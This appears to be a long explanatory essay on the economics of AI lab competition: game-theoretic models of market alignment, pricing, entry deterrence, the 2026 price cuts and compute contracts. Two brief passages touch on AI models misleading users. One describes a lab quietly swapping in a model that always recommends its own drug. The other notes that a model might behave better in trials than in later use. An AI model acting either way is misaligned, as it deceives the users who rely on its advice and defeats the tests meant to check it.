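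Consulting a second source doesn't help if each source ignores the other. Collina and colleagues model a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defense attorney, whose utilities add up to hers. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and she gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer acts as though she hears from nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defense makes half of the guilty cases indistinguishable from the innocent ones. She then averages 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone. If the lawyers respond to each other, she gets 2 in every equilibrium. Market alignment therefore helps users only if providers respond to their rivals, which requires knowing what those rivals offer.

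### One model for everyone, or a different one for each user

A real lab serves many people who want different things. In their follow-up, Collina and colleagues compare a personalized game, in which a provider can commit to a different conversation rule for each user, with an anonymous game, in which everyone gets the same rule. Chat applications that remember their users resemble the personalized game, while open-weight models and anonymous API access resemble the anonymous one.

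The Weak Market Alignment condition requires each provider's utility to be close to a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action. It also requires each user's utility to be close to a weighted sum of the providers' terms for her action. In the personalized game, this is enough for every user to get close to her benchmark in every equilibrium. A provider can improve its rule for one user without affecting the others, so the single-user proof applies to each user separately.

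The anonymous game can have a very bad outcome under the same condition. Suppose two users can each guess a number from 1 to 20 that two labs know, or decline to guess. A user gets 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong guess, and 0.1 for declining. A blind guess yields 0.05 on average, so an uninformed user declines. Lab 1 gains 0.25 if user 1 guesses correctly and 0.75 if user 2 declines. Lab 2 gains 0.25 if user 2 guesses correctly and 0.75 if user 1 declines.

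If both labs' models reveal nothing, both users decline, and each lab gets 0.75 while each user gets 0.1. This is an equilibrium without personalization, because a lab could only reveal the number to both users at once, which would leave it with 0.25. With personalization, lab 1 can reveal the number only to user 1 and gain 0.25 without changing what user 2 does, and lab 2 can do the same with user 2. When both labs do this, each user gets 1 and each lab gets 0.25. The labs would be better off if neither could personalize, much as two labs can be better off if neither trains a new model.

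Anonymous models can still serve everyone under a stricter condition, Strong Market Alignment, which requires each provider's own utility to be close to a weighted sum of its users' utilities. If one rule is best for all users, such as telling everyone everything, providers want to offer it. If no single rule is best for all, a provider can use the first round of conversation to ask which kind of user it is talking to. This takes one round and gives users no reason to lie. But a new user can break the guarantee for existing ones. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which adding one user, whom the provider prefers to keep uninformed, cuts an existing user's utility from 1 to 2/3. In the personalized game, existing users keep their guarantee when someone new arrives.

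The stronger guarantee applies to personalized products, where the assumption that labs commit before users choose is less realistic. Personalization usually depends on memory and instructions, which a lab can change much faster than a base model. Publishing weights is the firmest commitment a lab can make, but it gives everyone the same model.

### Do real models satisfy the condition?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of imperfect models can match a person better than any single model does. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini stood in for the person and rated 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, with instructions to judge like an ordinary person with common sense. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 reword those instructions in 100 ways, which produced 100 slightly different raters. Another test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The target was the average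 rating by real people, and the raters came from 100 rewordings of an instruction to rate films like an average viewer.

They chose the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. With all 100 raters, the best combination had a mean squared error 52 percent below that of the best single rater on ETHICS and about 75 percent below it on MovieLens. When the weights had to sum to one, the reductions were 52 and 71 percent. On MovieLens, a simple average did worse than the best single rater. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that suitable weights exist, not that they are equal. The results were similar when the raters started from six distinct viewpoints, such as those of a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios.

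The conditions of these tests favor the idea. All the raters are versions of one model, and on ETHICS the "human" they are compared with is also a version of that model. A market with a handful of labs also offers far fewer than 100 options. OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys, is a harder test because it contains the answers of real people and of nine different language models. The researchers sampled 50 people from each of four surveys, and a weighted combination of models again matched them better than the best single model did. The fit generally improved as more models were added.

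In the follow-up, Collina and colleagues used demographic groups from OpinionQA as the users. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match. Across all groupings, the hardest groups had errors 5 to 20 percent above average. Errors for Strong Market Alignment were 30 to 40 percent larger than for the weak version, and the bound for anonymous models multiplies the strong version's errors by a factor that reflects how much weight any provider gives to the worst-served group. With a single model, this factor ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000. Even at 7, an error of 0.05 would loosen the guarantee by 2 × 0.05 × 7 = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving little of the guarantee. Adding one or two models cut the factor by orders of magnitude.

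All of these tests measure the opinions that models express, whereas the theorem is about what providers gain from users' actions. A model can share a user's views on gender or the economy while its maker profits from steering her purchases. The tests also measure average errors, while the proofs assume a limit on the largest error. The results make it plausible that a varied set of models surrounds most people's preferences, but they provide little evidence about whether the labs' commercial interests do.

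### If a lab can change its model after users adopt it

Suppose both drug makers offer honest models and the doctor has chosen B's. B then quietly replaces it with a model that always recommends drug B. B's payoff rises from 14 to 15, and the doctor's falls from 10 to 7. If she notices and moves to A's honest model, B's payoff returns to 14, so B is no worse off than before the switch. This happens because the makers in this game care only about prescriptions. A lab that also earned money from her use would lose that revenue when she left, which gives it a reason to stay honest that this game leaves out.

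A doctor who expects the swap has no reason to trust the honest version. The game then becomes what economists call cheap talk, in which sending a message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Maker B prefers its own drug for every patient, so it would always send whichever message made the doctor most likely to prescribe it, and she would learn nothing from consulting B alone.

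When interests are closer, cheap talk can carry some information. Garrido-Merchán applies Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 result. The unknown fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants her action to equal the number, the speaker wants it to be higher by a bias b, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own target. Without commitment, the speaker can at most convey which of N intervals contains the number, where N is the largest integer with 2bN(N − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which conveys no information.

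With a bias of 0.1, the listener can learn only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the speaker could commit to a reporting rule, it would report the exact number, because vague reports do not raise the listener's action on average and make it miss the speaker's target by more. In this example, both sides are worse off without commitment, and further conversation does not change that.

Collina and colleagues accept that cheap talk may become the better description as AI agents keep more memory between sessions and change over time. Labs currently change base models more slowly than users can react, but this isn't true of instructions, so the guarantee is more convincing for what a model knows and can do than for which products it recommends.

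### If users cannot see what a model does

The proof also fails if users can't tell a better model from a worse one, because a lab then can't attract them by training a better one. If both drug makers offer self-serving models and the doctor uses A's, B's payoff stays at 7 even if it switches to an honest model, so the self-serving models remain an equilibrium. Market alignment still holds exactly, but it no longer helps the doctor.

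Users of a private model never see its full conversation rule, so they infer it from trials, other people's experience and published tests. This works best for qualities that show up quickly, such as whether code runs, and less well for a slight bias in medical advice, which a doctor might notice only after hundreds of patients. These inferences would fail altogether if a model behaved better in trials than in later use.

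### If labs update their models in turn

Labs release models repeatedly and at different times. In the game in *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025), providers take turns retraining, each knowing which users its rivals already predict correctly. A user picks at random among the providers whose prediction is correct for her, and picks none if all are wrong. A provider therefore gains most from correct predictions for users whom no rival predicts correctly. It can train for market share by giving each user a weight of 1/(1 + r), where r is the number of rivals that are already correct for her.

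Suppose there are two possible models. Model 1 is correct for 80 percent of users, model 2 for 75 percent, and both for 60 percent. If two providers both use model 1, each gets 40 percent of users and the remaining 20 percent are unserved. If one provider switches to model 2, it gets the 15 percent whom only it serves and half of the shared 60 percent, or 45 percent in all. Its rival's share rises to 50 percent, only 5 percent of users are unserved, and neither provider can gain by switching again.

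When two providers start with the same model, the first to update gives up the better model, so it is better to update last. A provider that could commit to keeping model 1 would get the 50 percent and leave its rival to switch. In this example, updating first therefore hurts a provider while committing first helps it, although in both cases it moves before its rival.

Einav and Rosenfeld ran the game on two sets of criminal-justice records and one of census records, with several standard learning methods and two to six providers. The market nearly settled within two rounds. With a simple linear method, the share of users whom at least one provider served correctly rose by 17 to 64 percent. With two providers, the one that moved last had, on average, a market share 3.6 percentage points larger. With three or more, moving first was better because the first provider could claim a group of users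 and leave the others to compete for the rest. In one run with three providers, the first mover won 36 percent of the market with a model that was wrong for more than half of all users. When two providers have the same set of models to choose from, neither can hold more than two thirds of the market they serve.

Collina and colleagues also simulated their game with up to six providers taking turns. Each provider began with the rule it would choose as a monopolist. Providers the user had not chosen then looked for rules that were better for both themselves and her, until none could find one. She always ended up with at least the theorem's V* − 2ε, and usually more. In most cases, adding a second provider was enough to bring a significant gain.

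Users can therefore do well even if providers keep changing their models, as long as users see each change and can choose again. Commitment protects them from changes they don't see. But both sets of simulations treat updates as free and immediate. If three labs trained new base models one after another, at seven months each, two rounds would take three and a half years, and users' needs would have changed by then. If each lab instead updated its existing model with three weeks of post-training, two rounds would take about four months.

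### Training costs, unequal labs and prices

None of these games includes the cost of training, but the single-provider proof can accommodate it. Suppose switching to the best rule costs a provider F, measured in the same units as its utility. The provider then switches only if it gains more than F, and by the same steps the user gets at least V* − 2ε − F. In the drug example, the losing maker gains 8(1 − q) by outbidding the winner. If a new model costs 2 per patient, the bidding can stop at q = 0.75, and the doctor gets 9.25 instead of 10. The more expensive retraining is, the further labs can drift from what users want before a rival gains by responding. Long, costly training makes a lab's commitment credible, but it therefore also weakens the competition that makes the commitment useful to users.

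The games are also of little use for analyzing a lab that is ahead. Collina and colleagues give all providers the same information. Their follow-up allows providers to have different information, but it compares each user's outcome only with what a perfectly aligned provider could offer using the information all providers have in common. Rivals can therefore discipline a leader only on tasks they can also do. If one lab's model can diagnose a disease that no other model can, the theorem does not guarantee that the lab will share the diagnosis honestly.

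Users in these games also pay nothing. A maker with the only honest model could charge the doctor up to 3 per patient, the difference between her payoff of 10 with the model and her payoff from prescribing without advice. How much of that benefit she kept would depend on what rival makers charged.

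## Prices once training has been paid for

Training is a sunk cost once a model is finished, so the best price depends only on what users will pay, what rivals offer and what it costs to serve another request. But a lab that expects a low price may decide not to train a model, so price competition also affects how many models exist.

### Why the training bill drops out of the price

Suppose a finished model costs 2 per user to serve, and 120 − 10p users will buy it at a price of p. If training cost F, the lab's profit is

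(p − 2)(120 − 10p) − F.

The training cost, F, lowers profit by the same amount at every price, so it doesn't change which price is most profitable. At that price, 7, 50 users buy and the lab earns 250 before subtracting the training cost. The lab makes a profit of 150 if training cost 100, and loses 150 if it cost 400. In the second case, raising the price to 9 to recover more of the cost would increase the loss to 190.

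Before training, the lab should compare the training cost F with the 250 it expects to earn, so it would train if F were 100 but not if F were 400. A lab that needs cash for its next training run should also charge 7, because that price raises the most cash. Charging less can make sense if it wins customers who will buy later models, but that decision depends on future revenue, not on what the lab has already spent on training.

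### Two labs that train and then set prices

The earlier game with two labs and one user fixed the price at 10. In this version, the labs set their own prices, and there are 100 users who each value an old model at 12 and a new one at 15. Serving a user costs 2, and training a new model costs 200. Both labs decide at the same time whether to train, see each other's models, and then set prices at the same time. Each user takes the better deal or, if the deals are equal, the better model.

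If both labs trained, their models are identical. If both charge 8, either lab could charge slightly less and win every user, and the same is true at any price above 2. The price therefore falls to 2, the marginal cost, and each lab loses the 200 it spent on training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883.

If only A trained, B can cut its price to 2 at most, which gives users 12 − 2 = 10. A can charge 5 and give them 10 as well, so it wins them all and earns 3 from each. Its margin equals the gap in quality between the two models. The labs' profits after training costs are as follows (A's first):

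| | B trains | B keeps the old model |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | −200, −200 | 100, 0 |
| **A keeps the old model** | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

When the price is fixed, both labs train. When it isn't, there are three equilibria. In two of them, exactly one lab trains. In the third, each lab trains with probability one third, so a lab that trains has a two-thirds chance of being alone and collecting 300. Its average revenue is therefore 200, which just covers its costs. One time in nine, both labs train and lose a combined 400.

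A lab can avoid this by starting its training run first and letting its rival see that it has, because the rival then does better by staying out. If both labs start in secret, neither learns about the other's run until they have spent much of the money.

Each user gets 10 whether one lab trains or neither does, because a lone leader charges users for the whole improvement. If both labs train, each user gets 13. The total for users and labs together is 1,000 if neither trains, 1,100 if one does and 900 if both do. In this example, the second training run benefits users even though it costs more than the value it adds.

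A provider can also earn a margin if its serving costs are lower than its rivals'. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example in which two providers answer a medical question equally well. One charges 6 cents per token and has costs of 1 cent, while the other charges 7 cents and has costs of 4 cents. If they competed on price for this task, the provider with lower costs would have to cut its price to 4 cents to be sure of winning, and would still earn a margin of 3 cents per token.

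### Markups when users disagree about which model is best

In practice, a slightly cheaper model does not win every customer, because users differ in which model suits them. Zhang and colleagues describe each buyer's choice as depending on capability, price and a random term for how well the model fits her needs. A lab that sets its prices at launch to maximize profit then follows the rule

(p − MC) / p = 1 / (λ(1 − S) + ε),

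where MC is marginal cost, λ measures how strongly buyers respond to price, S is the lab's total market share, and ε measures how much buyers reduce their use as the price rises. If λ is 3, S is 0.2 and ε is 0.6, the markup is a third of the price, so a model that costs $2 to serve sells for $3. With a share of 0.5, the price would be about $3.80, because a lab with many versions would win some of the buyers from itself by cutting the price of one. As λ grows, the price approaches marginal cost, as it does for identical models.

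The rule is hard to apply to real labs. Zhang and colleagues estimate λ at only about 0.7, so a 1 percent price increase would reduce a typical version's share by about 0.7 percent. If buyers respond that weakly, a lab should keep raising its price, and the rule has no solution. The estimate is probably too low, because it comes mainly from comparing versions with different prices. If expensive versions have advantages missing from the data, buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

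Because customers switch slowly, a lab also has reason to set its launch price carefully. A later price cut immediately lowers revenue from existing customers but takes weeks to attract new ones.

### When buyers combine several models

So far, each user has bought one model. Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu (2025), in *Markets for Models*, study a buyer who can buy several and average their predictions, such as a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay. The game has three stages:

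1. Each firm decides whether to enter the market at a cost c, and chooses what kind of model to train.
2. The firms see each other's choices and set prices simultaneously.
3. The buyer chooses which models to buy and how much weight to give each prediction.

The buyer knows each firm's methods but not its particular data. Her payoff is minus the expected squared error of her prediction, minus what she pays. A single model's expected squared error is the sum of its squared bias, its variance and noise that no model can predict. Bias is the error that would remain if the firm averaged its model's predictions over many fresh data sets. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one data set to the next. The firms' data sets are independent, so averaging their models reduces variance but can't remove a bias the models share.

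If each extra model helps the buyer less than the one before, there is an equilibrium in which she buys all of them, each at a price equal to what it adds:

pᵢ = U(all models) − U(all models except i),

where U is minus her expected error. If a firm charged more, she would drop its model, and if it charged less, it would give up money for nothing. If extra models can instead help more than earlier ones, she might drop several at once, so the prices also have to make that unattractive. A firm without competitors charges her everything its model is worth compared with predicting on her own.

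Suppose N firms use the same method, whose variance is V. The average of their models has a variance of V/N, or V/(N − 1) without one of them, so each firm can charge

V/(N − 1) − V/N = V/(N(N − 1)).

With V = 12, two firms would each charge 6, three would each charge 2, and four would each charge 1. If entry costs 1.5, three firms enter and each makes a profit of 0.5. Although the firms use the same method, their models make different mistakes, which keeps the price above the cost of serving the buyer.

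Worse models can therefore leave the buyer better off. Suppose entry costs 1, the models have no bias, the noise is 1, and the buyer's error without any model is 20. If the variance V is 1.9, a second firm could charge only 0.95, which is less than the cost of entry, so it stays out. The monopolist charges 17.1 and leaves the buyer with no gain. If V is 2, a second firm breaks even and enters. The buyer then has an error of 2 and pays 2 in total, so she gains 16. Her gain is smaller at higher variances. If V is 6, for example, three firms enter and she gains 14.

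Since each firm earns what it adds, the combination of firms and models that maximizes the total gain is always an equilibrium, but the firms can also end up in a worse one. If identical firms each enter at random, sometimes too many will pay the entry cost. More variance then reduces entry if fewer than about 1.5 firms enter on average, because it lowers a monopolist's profit. If more than that enter, it increases entry, because competitors can charge more for reducing one another's errors.

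Developers use several labs' models but typically send each request to one model instead of averaging many answers, so another lab's model is worth paying for only on tasks it does better or more cheaply. Frontier labs also train on much of the same text, so their models' errors are probably less independent than the theory assumes. Both differences bring prices closer to those in the Bertrand game.

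### An incumbent that chooses a worse model

An established firm can also commit to its model before a competitor decides whether to enter. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that the firm may then choose a model with more bias than the most accurate one, only to keep the competitor out.

For example, suppose the incumbent can use a flexible method, with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 6, or a rigid one, with a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 3.1. The entrant has only the flexible method, entry costs it 2.8, and both methods are biased in the same direction. Leaving out noise, the errors and the entrant's price are:

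| Incumbent's method | Error of the incumbent's model alone | Error of both models combined | Price the entrant could charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Rigid | 7.1 | 4.52 | 2.58 |

If the incumbent uses the flexible method, the competitor enters and each of them charges 3. If the incumbent uses the rigid method, its model is slightly less accurate, but the competitor would lose money by entering, so it stays out. The incumbent then has a monopoly and can charge 12.9, more than four times as much, if the buyer's error without any model is 20.

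The rigid model deters entry because averaging mainly reduces variance, and a rigid model has little variance to reduce. Its bias is in the same direction as the entrant's, so the two do not cancel. The result is wasteful because the buyer gets a slightly worse model and nobody makes the second model, which would have improved on the best single one by 3 at a cost of 2.8.

This strategy works only if the entrant believes that the incumbent will keep the inferior model. A lab is committed to a base model for months, but a new competitor needs years to build computing capacity, so it would care more about the incumbent's future models than its current one. The proof also shows only that deterrence is profitable at some entry costs. Deterrence is therefore a weak explanation for any lab's choice of model today.

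### When one lab has to price first

If labs set prices in turn, the one that waits has an advantage. *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (Mahmood, 2024) analyzes a game in which lab A releases a model at a price of q per prompt, and lab B sees q before setting its own price, p. Users retry each task until they get a satisfactory answer. If a model succeeds with probability V on each attempt, a user needs 1/V attempts on average, so her average cost per solved task is the price per prompt divided by V. For each task, she uses the model with the lower average cost, and she picks B's if the costs are equal.

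Let κ be B's success rate on a task divided by A's. B wins the task if p is at most κq. A lab charges the same price for every task, so B can either charge a high price and win only the tasks where κ is highest, or charge less and win more. B can always win at least one task. A earns money only if B prefers the high price.

Suppose there are two tasks and κ is higher for task 1. At a price of p, a·exp(−bp) users want each task done, where a can differ between tasks and b, their sensitivity to price, is the same for both. A then earns nothing, whatever it charges, if

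κ₂/κ₁ > a₁/(a₁ + a₂).

B can charge up to κ₁q if it wants to win only task 1, and up to κ₂q, a lower price, if it wants to win both. When q is low, price hardly reduces demand, so B compares κ₁a₁ with κ₂(a₁ + a₂), and the condition makes winning both tasks worth more. When q is higher, the lower price also keeps more users, so B takes both tasks at every q.

Suppose A's model succeeds on 50 percent of attempts at both coding and writing, while B's succeeds on 60 percent for coding and 45 percent for writing. Then κ is 1.2 for coding and 0.9 for writing, a ratio of 0.75. If coding makes up half of the demand, A earns nothing, although its model is better at writing. If coding makes up 80 percent, B may leave writing to A, but only if A charges no more than about 22 percent of the price it would choose without a competitor. A's revenue is then about 9 percent of what it could have earned alone.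 Mahmood concludes that the first lab to market needs to be far ahead on at least one use.

A loses all its revenue only because the labs in this game maximize revenue and serving is free. If serving a prompt cost each lab 1, A could charge up to about 1.11 and keep the writing task, because B would have to price below its own cost to take it. A also can't respond to B's price. Real labs can, and they sell several models, so they can charge different prices for easy and hard tasks. Mahmood also leaves out development costs. If A had to pay them and expected no revenue, it would not train a model, and B would have the market to itself.

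### What happened to prices from 2024 to 2026

Labs could reprice constantly, but they mostly set a price at release and leave it. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the list prices of closed-weight versions changed in 4.8 percent of version-months, or about once every 21 months for a given version. But capability still became much cheaper, because new versions offered more of it for the same money. The yearly change depends greatly on what the measure compares:

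| Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Prices of versions already on sale, each counted equally | −14% |
| Prices of versions already on sale, weighted by use | about +11% |
| Average price paid per token | −17% |
| Price per token, adjusted for capability and other features | −71% |
| Cost of reaching a given benchmark score | about −92% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the first four. The use-weighted prices rose because the developers of two popular versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, ended low introductory prices once many people were using them. The average price paid falls much more slowly than the adjusted price because it isn't adjusted for buyers moving to better models.

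The last figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given score falls 13-fold a year. A fall of 71 percent is only about 3.4-fold. The two differ partly because the cost of a score depends on how many tokens a model needs as well as the price of each token. If one model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 to solve a problem, the solution costs 10 cents. If an equally capable successor charges $3 and needs 3,000 tokens, the price per token has fallen by 70 percent and the cost of the solution by 91 percent.

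The two measures also follow different models. The adjusted price gives more weight to heavily used versions, whether or not they are good value, while the cost of a score can fall as soon as one cheap model reaches it. A developer can also train a small model to do well on a popular test without making it as useful as the larger models with the same score, which would make capability look cheaper than it is.

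An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year and attributes it to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

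All these measures miss private discounts. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that some start-ups were receiving more than $3 million in combined credits from several AI companies, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *美AI巨头为抢客户大打价格战* (2026). Founders used competing offers to bargain for better terms. Prices for these customers may be much more flexible than list prices.

### The price cuts of 2026

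Public prices became more flexible in the summer of 2026. In June, Google cut its cheapest AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80 percent, about three weeks after launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that such cuts often take months. More followed, as Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, recounts. Prices here are for a million tokens of input and output:

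| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | from $2.50 and $15 to $2 and $12 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20, for three months |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, a new version | $2 and $10 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, a new version | $4 and $20, against $5 and $25 for Opus 5 |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributed the July price cuts to efficiency. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to cut serving costs by 20 percent and had made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. Even if both gains applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, they would lower its serving cost by only about 30 percent. Other savings may explain some of the rest of the cut, but Luna may also have had a large profit margin. If there were no other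 savings and the new price still covered Luna's serving cost, that cost was at most 29 percent of the old price before the efficiency gains.

Competitors gave OpenAI a reason to pass savings on. Woolf points out that without the cut, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have beaten Luna on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot had all released inexpensive models within eight days in July, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. Woolf thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to each other. The timing is only weak evidence for this. They released their September models on the same day, so neither could have built its model in response to the other's release, although each could have chosen its price late.

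Some price cuts did not affect headline prices. Claude Fable 5.1 cost the same as Fable 5 for input and output, but Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75 percent. Cached input is text that the provider has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation that a coding agent sends again at every step. Woolf puts cached input at 96 to 99 percent of agents' spending, in which case the price cut would lower their bills by 70 to 75 percent. If that figure is instead cached input's share of tokens, the saving is smaller, because other tokens cost ten to fifty times as much as cached ones at Fable 5's prices. An index of input and output prices would not show the saving in either case.

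Revenue can rise even as tokens get cheaper. On the software company Vercel's model marketplace, the average cost per token fell 57 percent from April to October, but total spending rose.

### Are frontier models becoming a commodity?

A commodity is a product that buyers consider the same whoever sells it, so they buy it from the cheapest seller. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur (2026) argue from five premises that access to frontier models will become a commodity and that competition will push its price towards marginal cost. Investors are expected to put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that if commodity pricing left the industry with a net margin of 5 percent, it would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recover that sum in five years.

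*Models are only partly interchangeable.* OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier, their models get similar scores, and open-weight models are good enough for a growing share of work. But models with similar scores aren't always interchangeable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was more popular than a cheaper Gemini model. Small differences can also have large effects. Zhang and colleagues estimate that being one standard deviation more capable multiplies a version's share by about fifteen. A lab can charge more while it has such a lead.

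*The labs have similar costs.* They adopt each other's methods quickly, and Narayanan and Kapur expect serving costs to become even more alike than training costs. Yet a lab that makes serving cheaper can keep the savings as profit until its rivals catch up. Rontogiannis and colleagues used models from the open Llama and Qwen families to test an auction in which providers compete to answer questions. The winner's price was close to its cost on some tasks and well above it on others.

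*Any lab can serve the whole market.* A lab can serve customers almost anywhere, whereas railways had local monopolies. This premise fails if labs run out of chips, because a lab with no spare capacity gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarce computing power to keep margins high, but Narayanan and Kapur think the scarcity will be temporary.

*Labs can change prices freely and do not collude.* The price cuts of 2026 support this, although labs still rarely change the prices of most versions. Quick repricing can also weaken competition, because a lab that expects its rival to match a price cut within days has little to gain from making one. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that labs could keep prices high this way, because sellers of models slightly behind the frontier would undercut them.

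*Switching costs almost nothing.* This is close to true of developers who use a marketplace, but less so of large companies.

Narayanan and Kapur also support their argument with the history of six industries that needed heavy investment in infrastructure. Four of them (railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines) ended up with thin margins, while cloud computing and chip manufacturing did not. Cloud providers made it costly for customers to leave, and the chipmaker TSMC came close to a monopoly on the most advanced chips. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar instead blames regulation for the low returns of railways, electricity and telecoms. If he is right, those three industries are weaker evidence of what competition alone would do to AI labs.

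Even if access to models becomes a commodity, the labs may still earn more than commodity profits. Narayanan and Kapur expect them to move into products that are harder to replace, such as AI workers that build up knowledge of a company's procedures and store its documents. A customer that left would lose that knowledge or have to pay to rebuild it. Some attempts at such products have already failed, including OpenAI's store for customized chatbots, and large customers may insist on being able to take their data elsewhere. Labs also have to compete with Microsoft and Google, which can add AI to software that companies already buy. Big Technology also expects profits to come from products, where the labs will face many more competitors.

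The argument is about the long run, after progress from ever-larger training runs slows. In 2026 it fitted cheap models much better than the strongest ones. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent when open-weight models were close substitutes, but did not change the price of its most powerful version that day. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed similarly, and both cost $10 for input and $50 for output. But Anthropic charged $0.25 for cached input and OpenAI charged $1, so even with their strongest models, the labs were competing on the price that matters most to heavy users.

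## Computing power bought years ahead

A lab can cut its price in a day, but it needs spare chips to serve the customers that the lower price attracts. Its chip supply depends largely on contracts it signed long before. Anthropic's agreement with Google runs from April 2026 to July 2033, enough time for twelve consecutive seven-month training runs. Such contracts commit the lab to an amount of computing but don't fix its use. Although a lab can't turn one base model into another, it can use the same chips for training one month and for serving customers the next.

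Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies. How Anthropic's computing costs divide between serving and training is less clear. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts its computing and infrastructure costs at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would be about a quarter of that total. But he also puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion, which is more than the total, so the two articles must define these costs differently.

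### How limited capacity keeps prices up

When two labs with identical models compete on price alone, the price falls to marginal cost. *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) showed that this happens only if each seller can serve every customer. In the paper's game, two firms choose their capacities simultaneously, see each other's choice, and then set prices simultaneously. Neither can sell more than its capacity.

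Suppose two labs face buyers who will take a total quantity Q at a price of P = 1 − Q, and both capacity and serving are free. If each lab has a capacity of 1/3 and charges 1/3, buyers want 2/3, which is what the labs can supply. A lab that cuts its price gains nothing, because it is already selling all its capacity. A lab that raises its price to p keeps only the buyers its rival can't serve, so it earns p(1 − p − 1/3). This is highest at p = 1/3, so raising the price doesn't help either.

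Nor does either lab want a different capacity. If the rival has y and both labs sell everything they can, a lab with capacity x earns x(1 − x − y). Its best choice is x = (1 − y)/2, which is 1/3 when y is 1/3. This is the outcome that Antoine Augustin Cournot derived in 1838 for firms that compete by choosing quantities. Larger capacities lead to lower prices:

| Capacity of each lab | Price | Revenue of each lab |
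|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 1/2 | Varies between 1/8 and 1/4 | 1/16 on average |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, no single price is stable. Each lab gains by undercutting a rival's high price, but when prices get low it earns more by charging 1/4 to the buyers its rival can't serve. Both labs therefore choose prices at random within that range.

If capacity is free, the Cournot outcome is not the only equilibrium. In another, one lab builds enough for the whole market and earns 0.125, while the other builds only about 0.29 and earns 0.043. Kreps and Scheinkman prove that the Cournot outcome is the only equilibrium if extra capacity costs anything, even if it is cheap compared with serving.

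The theorem also assumes that when the cheaper firm sells out, its product has gone to the buyers who value it most. Suppose the cheaper lab instead serves people in random order. At a price of 1/3, it can serve half of those who want to buy. The other lab could then charge 1/2, sell 1/4 and earn 1/8, which is more than the 1/9 it would earn by also charging 1/3, so a price of 1/3 is no longer an equilibrium. According to Roerade's summary of the later literature, Davidson and Deneckere (1986) found that outcomes tend to be more competitive than Cournot's. A lab that puts the same usage limit on every subscriber doesn't favor the customers who value the model most, so scarce chips probably raise AI prices less than the theorem implies.

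The original result also requires extra capacity to be expensive at short notice. If a lab can rent extra chips at short notice for 0.2 per unit, it can profitably undercut any price above that, and the price settles at about 0.2. If the extra capacity costs 1/3 or more per unit, the result still holds.

### The price of short notice

Chips at short notice were expensive in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared the prices that data-centre companies disclosed for contracts of different lengths:

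| How long the buyer is bound | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| Three years | More than $20 million |
| Five years or more | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

Contract length explains only part of the gap, because the contracts also differ in date, chip type and the buyer's credit, and the companies don't all measure power in the same way. Another deal still fits the pattern. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for a data centre of roughly 300 megawatts, or about $50 million per megawatt per year. After an initial period, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

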